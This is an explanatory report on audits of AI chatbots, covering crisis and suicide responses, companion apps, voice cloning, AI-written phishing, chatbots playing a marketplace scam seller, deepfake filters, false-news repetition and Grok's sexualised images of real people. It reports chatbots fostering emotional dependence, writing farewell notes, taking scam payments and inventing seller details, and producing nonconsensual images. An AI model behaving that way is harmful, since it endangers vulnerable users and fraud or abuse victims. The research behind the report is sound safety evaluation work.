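The prompt worked best on behaviour it explicitly discouraged. A chatbot has to notice a hint about suicide before it can respond to it, and an instruction to prioritise safety apparently didn't help with that. Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they wrote before answering. In 30% of cases, that reasoning mentioned a warning sign when discussing a teenager's opening message but didn't treat it as a risk.

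Even when the saved reasoning noted the risk, 58% of replies failed if it didn't plan all the required steps. The failure rate was 66% when the reasoning missed the risk and 14% when it noted the risk and planned every step. Some chatbots deliberately left out a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. The AI judge marked 68% of these replies as failures, but this can't settle how persistent a chatbot should be, because the rubric already required that step.

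Other tests also found that chatbots struggle with indirect signs. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, found that all the platforms it tested missed scattered clues to a crisis. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic found that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble with subtle signs and long conversations.

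The results also depended on how the user reacted. When a simulated teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt but by only 1.6 points with it. The prompt helped less when the teenager pushed back against a refusal to give a mental health diagnosis. Failures then rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it.

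A company can use such a prompt only for users it knows to be teenagers. If its age checks identified 70% of them and the rest got the ordinary version, the average failure rate would be 0.7 × 24.9% + 0.3 × 43.3%, or about 30%. The choice of product could matter more than the prompt, since GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without it and Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time with it.

### Companion chatbots

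Companion chatbots have done worse than general assistants in both audits that compared them directly. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), a researcher posed in turn as a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one who was using drugs. He played each role once with each of 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants, for 75 conversations in all. Two paediatricians then scored the transcripts without knowing which chatbot's replies they were reading.

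The general assistants' responses were judged appropriate 83% of the time, compared with 22% for the companions. The general assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73% of conversations, and the companions did so in 11%. The sample was small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Only 9 of the 25 products had any process for verifying age, even counting those that only asked for a date of birth.

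That study predates California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) and most of today's models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is more recent. The team, mostly from a Singapore government agency, collected 960 conversations from public chatbot interfaces between May and July 2026. An AI model played six characters, including teenagers and an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model counted harmful behaviours in the chatbots' replies, such as validating a user's hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

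The companion apps, Replika and three characters on Character.AI, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. At least five harmful behaviours appeared in 77% of Replika's conversations and 85% to 93% of those with the Character.AI characters, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The "Therapist" character did slightly worse than the "Bully Cheerleader", so Character.AI's poor results were not due only to the inclusion of a character presented as a bully.

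The general chatbot Grok 4.3 was about as bad as the companion chatbots. It showed at least five harmful behaviours in 83% of conversations, even though it fully recognised the user's risk in 85%. Being a general assistant doesn't make a product safe, and a chatbot can recognise that someone is suicidal and still respond harmfully. Liao and colleagues couldn't tell whether training, instructions or product design was responsible.

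Their counts are less certain than Brewster and colleagues' scores. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but nobody checked the AI judge's scores against scores from the experts. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most when users of companion apps moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. These problems could change the exact numbers, but they probably can't account for differences this large, especially since paediatricians found a similar gap a year earlier. The characters were Singaporean, so the study doesn't show how the apps treat users in California or whether their makers comply with SB 243.

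### Whether newer models are safer

The nonprofit Transluce published the largest of these audits in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were designed to be difficult cases. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that AI judges looked for.

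In Transluce's tests with simulated users, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than earlier models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is strong evidence of progress because every model faced the same simulated users. However, the older models may have done better in their original apps, since Transluce could test them only without the apps' safeguards.

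The remaining problems mostly arose when the user asked for help with a task. Recent models still sometimes wrote stories about suicide when details suggested that the user was the main character, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same response. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support but still write the farewell note. An audit that only checked whether the model referred the user to support would pass that response.

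Nepal and colleagues' finding that newer versions persist less is consistent with these results. A model can become much less likely to encourage suicide and also quicker to drop a referral. The newer versions they tested also came out after the last ones Transluce tested. But given these results, a company can't assume an update is safer in every respect just because earlier updates were.

### How well the results apply to real users

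Nepal et al. and Mock et al. both tested models through an API, the connection that software developers use. A consumer app may add its own instructions, filters and crisis banners, so the same model could behave better in the app. For example, Fable 5.1 did much better in Anthropic's own test of long conversations when given the claude.ai instructions.

Transluce compared models in their apps and through the API, with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from any hotline banners displayed beside the conversation. Anthropic's result concerns one model and one test, so both findings can be true. API results are therefore a reasonable first estimate of how a chatbot talks to people in its app, but they don't include the banners.

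Simulated users are a bigger weakness. Nepal and colleagues' simulated user refused help in the same words every time and gave no reasons, whereas a real person might hesitate, explain or change their mind. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which should make its simulated users more realistic.

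These audits don't reproduce a relationship that develops over months. Their conversations mostly lasted between one and about twenty exchanges, and the user usually began in distress. More than half of nine people interviewed about their delusional spirals with a chatbot had first used it for work or other practical tasks, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. The article says a researcher named Moore came to believe that simulations were not enough and turned to people's real chat logs. Those logs show what happened, but mostly to people who were harmed and came forward, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

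AI judges add errors of their own. Mock and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of clinicians in 91% of comparisons, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 comparisons were about the quality of the replies, and agreement on those was 0.66 on a scale similar to kappa. In Rein and colleagues' audit, longer replies also tended to score higher. Adjusting for length moved the top model down to seventh place, though some of its extra words may have been useful, such as a safety plan.

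Most importantly, no audit measured an outcome. The audits involved no real users who might have called the hotline or been harmed, so their results can't be used to estimate how many injuries a better score would prevent. The researchers also chose many difficult cases, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary conversations. OpenAI has tried to measure those in its own traffic.

### How a chatbot can meet the law and still fail

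SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol that includes referring suicidal users to crisis services. Suppose a user writes that she has thought about killing herself, and the chatbot gives her a crisis line number. She says she would prefer to keep talking. For the next hour, the chatbot agrees that nobody else understands her and promises always to be there. The operator has a protocol and the chatbot made the referral, so the operator has probably met this requirement. Encouraging her to hurt herself might have breached the law's separate requirement to prevent such content, but making her more dependent on the chatbot is different.

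The yearly referral counts that SB 243 requires won't show this difference. If operators count conversations that contain a referral, all 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit would score 100%. If they count every referral, Gemini 3.7 Flash's total before the change of subject would be about eleven times that of Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini would then look far more protective, even though it almost never asked whether the user was safe.

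Some laws, such as Oregon's, also cover what the chatbot does after a referral. Under Adam's Law, an operator could use the required risk assessment to test how its chatbot responds after a child declines help, and regulators could ask to see the results. Requiring a minimum number of repeated referrals would be premature, because nobody has yet tested which response persuades more people to accept help.

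## Tests of protection against scams, sexual deepfakes and false claims

Auditors can also pose as people who want to harm others. They ask a product to clone a stranger's voice or write a scam email, and record whether it refuses. In other audits, they ask chatbots about false news stories to see how often the chatbots repeat them. A chatbot that stops repeating falsehoods protects everyone who uses it, but refusing to clone a voice protects the scammer's intended victim only if the scammer doesn't switch to another product.

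### Cloning a voice without permission

Voice-cloning software copies a person's voice from a recording and can then read any text aloud in that voice. A product could check for consent by, for example, asking the speaker to read a new sentence and comparing it with the recording. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six popular products lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the testers could "easily create" a clone with those four products from publicly available audio.

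Only two of the six voice-cloning products, Descript and Resemble AI, had meaningful safeguards, eWEEK (2025) reported. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify relied on customers to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice, which won't stop anyone who is willing to lie. The companies may have improved their products since then. Consumer Reports argued that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law, so regulators might not need a new law to act.

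### Scam emails sent to older volunteers

Phishing messages trick people into revealing information or sending money. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test both whether chatbots would write such messages and whether people would fall for them. They sent each of six leading models 40 requests, ten of each of four kinds. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one kind, though the exact rates are uncertain because the samples were so small. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* also found that chatbots were inconsistent from one session to the next, so a refusal during an audit doesn't prove that a product reliably refuses.

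The team then sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be between 6% and 18%. The links led to a page explaining the study, so the result doesn't show how many people would have given a scammer their bank details.

Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their employees with 5.8% of test emails. The two figures measure different things, because the 11% is a share of volunteers, most of whom received more than one email. The comparable figure is 4.5%, since 12 of the 268 emails sent to volunteers succeeded. The tests also differed in other ways. Reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails out of several dozen, which would raise the success rate. The volunteers' knowledge that they were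 in a study about emails would lower it.

The test had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made the messages more persuasive. In an earlier study led by Heiding, university students were about as likely to click on links in ChatGPT's phishing emails as in human ones. AI's main advantage for criminals may therefore be that it produces endless variations at almost no cost. AI may do better than people in longer conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, an experiment described in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), an AI scam agent got people to comply 46% of the time over a week of conversation, compared with 18% for human operators. Popular safety filters detected none of the romance scam conversations.

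### Models that run the scam themselves

The cost of paying people to keep up conversations with victims has limited how many victims fraudsters can reach. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, tested whether current models would do this work (*I Do Intend to Deliver*, 2026). Squire gave ten models ordinary instructions to play the seller in a common online marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The same model also played the buyer, who ranged from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

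The table shows the results for seven of the models, each of which had 120 conversations.

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Took money in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
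| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal rates alone would be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 conversations, but in 88 others it let the buyer pay on delivery, which removes the fraud. Models acting as sellers recognised the scam in 472 conversations and still took the money in 133 of them.

Squire instructed every simulated buyer to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee, so the 61% doesn't estimate how many people would pay. Each model also played both seller and buyer, so a high score could mean a willing seller or a gullible buyer. The guarded buyers, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, findable person, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three types of buyer. Some sellers invented a name or phone number, so asking for a seller's details protects a buyer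 only if the buyer checks them.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Police and policy experts helped design the questions. In 88.5% of responses, the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.9% contained drafts that needed more work, and 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately.

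Mai and colleagues asked models for information and materials, whereas Squire asked them to carry out the fraud. An experienced fraudster may learn little from a model and still find it useful as cheap labour. Mai and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and made only low-effort attempts to get around safeguards, so their figures probably understate what a determined criminal could obtain now.

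Results on one kind of fraud are also a poor guide to results on another. Grok wrote phishing emails for Reuters in 2025, but Grok 4.7 refused in every conversation to run Squire's scam. Claude and GPT-5 were the most reluctant to write phishing emails, yet newer models from the same companies mostly agreed to play the seller.

### Filters against sexual deepfakes

Developers of image generators can filter the training images, users' requests and the generated images. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such filtering works against AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

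Filtering the training data is meant to leave the model unable to produce such images. Developers compare files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and use classifiers to look for unknown ones. Some also consider removing adult sexual material, because a model can combine things it has learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with models trained on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses. The models could still generate the combination. It isn't known how complete the filtering would have to be to prevent such combinations.

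Filters on requests and finished images can work well when the company runs the model on its own servers. But a filter that detects nudity can't determine whether an adult in the picture consented to the image. To protect adults reliably, a company may have to block all nudity, or all sexual edits to photographs of people.

Testing these filters is legally difficult. In the United States, generating sexual images of children is illegal even for a safety test. Kale and colleagues explain that only law enforcement may generate them, and police forces may lack the money or expertise to evaluate models. The hotlines that receive reports of abuse can store the material but can't test whether a model produces it. Developers therefore test with harmless substitutes or skip these tests, and a model that passes a test with substitutes could still produce the illegal images.

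Outsiders therefore can't measure a failure rate as they can for phishing, and must rely heavily on what developers tell them. Kale and colleagues want governments to let approved institutions run secure tests. The ban they describe concerns images of children, so auditors could in principle use photographs of adult volunteers to test whether filters block sexual images of adults.

Even a perfect filter at a leading company wouldn't cover models that anyone can download. These run on the user's computer, where the developer can't monitor requests or images, and users can remove the safeguards. "Nudifying" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, build on such models, and their makers have little reason to block the fake nudes they sell. Platforms that host downloadable models generally prohibit those capable of producing child abuse images, but enforcement varies. Researchers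 are trying to design models that stop working if someone retrains them for abuse, but developing this protection often requires training on the harmful material, which researchers can't legally use.

### When a blocked offender goes elsewhere

How much a safeguard in one product protects victims of misuse depends on what offenders do after it blocks them. As a rough approximation:

reduction in offences = share of offences that use the product × share of those it blocks × share of blocked offenders who give up

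Suppose scammers use one product for half of all voice-cloning scams, and a new consent check blocks 80% of their attempts to use it. If a quarter of the blocked scammers give up and the rest successfully switch to another product, the total number of scams falls by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10%, even though the company could truthfully advertise that it blocks 80% of scam attempts. If all the blocked scammers switched successfully, the total would not fall at all. In the Consumer Reports test, a scammer turned away by Descript or Resemble AI could have switched to any of four other products.

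Safeguards can still be useful when criminals are able to switch tools, because switching can take time or money, or give worse results. Mai and colleagues' study provides some evidence of worse results. Its 14 models included two "uncensored" ones, which other people had retrained to remove the safeguards. These gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses, four times the rate for all the models together. So safeguards do reduce the help a criminal gets, and switching to an uncensored model can provide more. But even the uncensored models gave nothing ready to use in most responses. Both were fairly small, and criminals who need more capable models may have fewer alternatives. The same probably isn't true of sexual deepfakes, since nudifying apps specialise in making them.

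A safeguard that makes scams slower or more expensive is also most likely to stop those that few people fall for. Squire's conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, including both sides. If one real person in 1,000 paid, a scammer would spend up to $15 on conversations for every fee of $35 to $70, and a tenfold increase in costs would make the scam unprofitable. If one person in ten paid, the conversations would cost up to 15 cents per fee, and the same increase would hardly matter.

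Criminals' choice of tools is harder to interpret. Three people forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages and write believable replies. OpenAI says it looks for scammers and cuts them off, and Anthropic says it has banned people who used Claude for phishing. If criminals keep using these products despite the risk of a ban, the alternatives are probably less convenient. But by the workers' accounts, the safeguards hadn't stopped them. A request to translate a friendly message can look innocent, so better refusal training might not help much.

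None of these studies measured how many offenders give up when a safeguard blocks them. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled scams and sexual deepfakes are, which makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard reduced them or moved them elsewhere. Whether people give up probably depends on who they are. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may lose interest if the first app blocks the request, but a criminal organisation can pay someone to find another. Restrictions on a widely used product, such as those on Grok's image tool discussed in the next section, could therefore prevent some casual abuse even though other tools remain available.

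### Chatbots that repeat false news

Substitution matters less for false claims, because most people who ask a chatbot about the news presumably want a true answer and won't look for a product that misleads them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false stories in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the share of responses containing false claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year, but chatbots also stopped declining to answer over the same period.

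| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. Chatbots gave more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Among the questions they answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than in the headline figure. Whether users were worse off depends partly on what they did when a chatbot didn't answer. Some may have given up, and others may have found the false story through a search engine.

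The results also vary a lot from month to month. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, found false claims in 28.5% of 330 responses in June 2025. In July the figure was 20%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and in August it was 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% in January 2026. These figures show no clear trend since mid-2025. The results probably vary in part because the regular audits use only ten false claims at a time, so a few unusually hard ones can change the result.

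Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard also uses different kinds of prompts. Some are neutral, some assume that the claim is true, and some imitate a person trying to spread misinformation. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure the risk to someone who asks an honest question. In August 2025, rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Euronews, 2025). *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, though this figure also counts refusals to answer.

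### Whether searching the web helps

A model that can't search the web has no information about events after its training, so its best response to a new rumour is that it can't verify it. A model with web access may find a correction or the false story itself. NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search, because chatbots now draw on unreliable sites, including some that propagandists created for chatbots to use. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals also made chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

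Perplexity already searched the web in August 2024, when NewsGuard found no false claims in its answers, but a year later its rate of false claims was nearly 47%, so web search can't fully explain the increase. NewsGuard's audits compared different versions of the products a year apart. A better test of the effect of search would be to give the same model the same questions on the same day, with search on and off.

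More recent results are better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions in July 2026 about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions asked neutrally whether something had happened, and half assumed that it had. On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time.

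NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, so one reliable link was enough to pass, even though the user might have clicked on another. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's left most of them uncorrected.

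Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The questions were unusual, so one in four isn't the error rate for everyday news questions. The objection about context is weaker, because context can come too late in an answer for many readers to see it. Meta AI, for example, presented a fabricated magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

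### Errors in ordinary news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on more general questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

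The 45% is therefore not a rate of false answers. An answer with a missing source is harder to check but may still be correct. The 20% is closer to the share of answers that could misinform a reader. Answers can also mislead without a factual error. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but subtly legitimised conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement.

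The EBU study also found an improvement in answers to the BBC's own questions. The share with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025. This is compatible with NewsGuard's finding that false claims became more common, because a chatbot can get better at summarising ordinary news while still repeating deliberate hoaxes. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). However, several generations of models have appeared since the study, so the figure may no longer describe current products.

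Audits of false claims can lead to quick but possibly narrow fixes. After NPR shared its results, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the searches that had failed, and Google said some of its answers had already changed. These changes help people who ask the same questions, but may not help those who ask about the next false story. Auditors therefore have to find new claims for each round, which makes it harder to tell whether a change in the score comes from the chatbots or the questions.

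## Measurements before and after a safeguard changed

An audit describes a product at one moment, so it can't show how much a particular safeguard contributed. Measuring the product before and after the safeguard changes can come closer. OpenAI has published such measurements for ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Outsiders made similar measurements for the chatbot Grok after X, the social network it is built into, restricted using it to sexualise photographs of real people.

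### ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported three measurements of the change.

| Problem | Live traffic: estimated fall in undesired replies | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies | Hard test conversations: share of good replies |
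|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The live-traffic figures come from real conversations and use the August 15 version of GPT-5 as their baseline. The clinicians rated 507 to 677 replies per problem and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. For the last column, an automated grader scored the new model and the previous GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per problem.

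The test scores look more like the other figures when converted to failure rates. On suicide and self-harm, the failure rate dropped from 23% to 9%, a 61% fall, close to the 65% in live traffic. On psychosis and mania, it dropped from 73% to 8%, an 89% fall, much larger than in live traffic. This larger fall is unsurprising because OpenAI picks test conversations that its models are likely to get wrong. The clinicians' smaller figures are harder to explain. The clinicians may have been stricter than the automated grader, or GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5.

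OpenAI wrote its own definition of success in guides that outside clinicians reviewed. A reply counted as undesired if it didn't fully comply with the guide, so a kind reply that left out a recommended step could be counted along with one that endorsed a delusion. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they judged about half of the replies undesired, that would mean a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which is enough to detect a large improvement.

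OpenAI also didn't publish the starting rate in live traffic, so a 65% fall could mean that undesired replies went from 10% of sensitive conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The figures also don't show how much of the fall came from the new model. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to the model together with "additional safeguards", and around the same time it expanded access to crisis lines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added break reminders.

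None of the three measurements counts harm to users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so if the 0.15% still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. The October figures suggest that many of them got better replies than they would have in August, but nobody outside their own circles knows how many called a crisis line, told a friend or were injured.

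### Risk that builds up across conversations

A user might write about feeling hopeless on Monday and ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines in a new chat on Thursday. A model that sees only Thursday's chat lacks the context that calls for caution. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a safeguard for such cases. A separate model writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation, and ChatGPT can consult the note later if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory.

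In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. Related training for long single conversations improved safe replies by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. OpenAI again gave no baseline for these figures, and this time it reported no results from live traffic.

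The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in a later conversation about something else. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, so such errors either seldom matter or are too rare to show up in ordinary use.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

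All of these safeguards depend on noticing that someone is at risk, which is difficult when so few users are. Take one million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time, both for these users and for everyone else:

- It correctly flags 0.99 × 1,500 = 1,485 people at risk and misses 15.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985 people who aren't at risk.
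- Of the 11,470 people it flags, 1,485, or about 13%, are true cases.

The detector is wrong only 1% of the time, but it raises almost seven false alarms for every true one because people who aren't at risk far outnumber those who are. With ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, such a detector would raise about 9 million false alarms a week and still miss 13,500 people at risk.

A company can make the detector stricter, but it will then miss more at-risk users. The second column below assumes that the stricter version flags 0.1% of users who aren't at risk and 80% of those who are.

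| Per million weekly users | 99% right for both groups | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,485 | 1,200 |
| At risk and missed | 15 | 300 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 13% | 55% |

Which version is better depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so the first detector would be acceptable for that, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police. ChatGPT's parental controls notify parents about possible danger to their teenager, and a parent who has had six false alarms may not take the seventh seriously. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

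Because so few users are at risk, before-and-after figures can also change a lot when only the detector changes. Suppose OpenAI improved the first detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other users instead of 1%. The number of people flagged would fall by 44%, from 11,470 to about 6,480, even though just as many people were at risk. Anyone who measured danger by the number of flags would wrongly conclude that it had fallen sharply. The 0.15% estimate has the same weakness, because a detector with a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody were at risk. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

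### How Grok filled X with sexualised images

Outsiders could count the pictures Grok produced because the chatbot posted them in public. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer, which was then called xAI and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, X users could reply to anyone's photograph with a request to Grok's account, which would edit the picture and post the result in the same thread. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes. AI Forensics points out in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that users didn't need any tricks to get around safeguards.

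Interest exploded on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and in the next nine it posted more than 4.4 million, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times. Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

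- Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies just over 3 million. Its definition covered men and children too, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear.
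- The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that pace, nine days would produce about 1.4 million.

The estimates differ by about a factor of two, which is close agreement given their different methods and definitions. The most serious figure, for sexualised images of children, is less certain. The Center found 101 such images in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds to the uncertainty.

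For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok removed most of the effort such forums require, because users no longer had to find a tool, upload a photograph and then look for somewhere to share the result.

### What changed after the restrictions

X first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9, depending on the time zone. Until then, verified accounts, which mostly belong to paying users, had made 22% of the images. If those accounts kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the limit would have cut the number of images by 78% without changing which requests Grok would fulfil for paying users.

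On January 14, X announced a second restriction. Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). xAI's lawyers later said in court that stringent safeguards had been in place since January 20.

AI Forensics found that 53% of the images Grok generated on X between December 25 and January 1 showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share had fallen below 10%. Most of this drop seems to have happened before X announced the second restriction, so X may have switched on the new filter early. The paywall could also have changed who was requesting images. Some users had probably lost interest as well, since a craze that increases the number of images 14-fold in nine days can fade quickly without any safeguard.

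Grok's behaviour outside X makes the filter a more convincing explanation. The announced restrictions covered Grok's account on X, but not its separate app and website. In mid-January, nine Reuters reporters sent the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other, saying that the person pictured hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In late January it did so in 29 of 43. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance, so a general change in Grok's underlying model probably doesn't explain the fall on X. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, which shows that a company could block them if it chose to.

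The filter on X also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) made the most careful later count, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. From February 19 to March 27, they repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies and collected about 2 million conversations, of which 50,041 contained an image they could analyse. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%. The cases continued throughout the five weeks, and the daily share exceeded 6% once.

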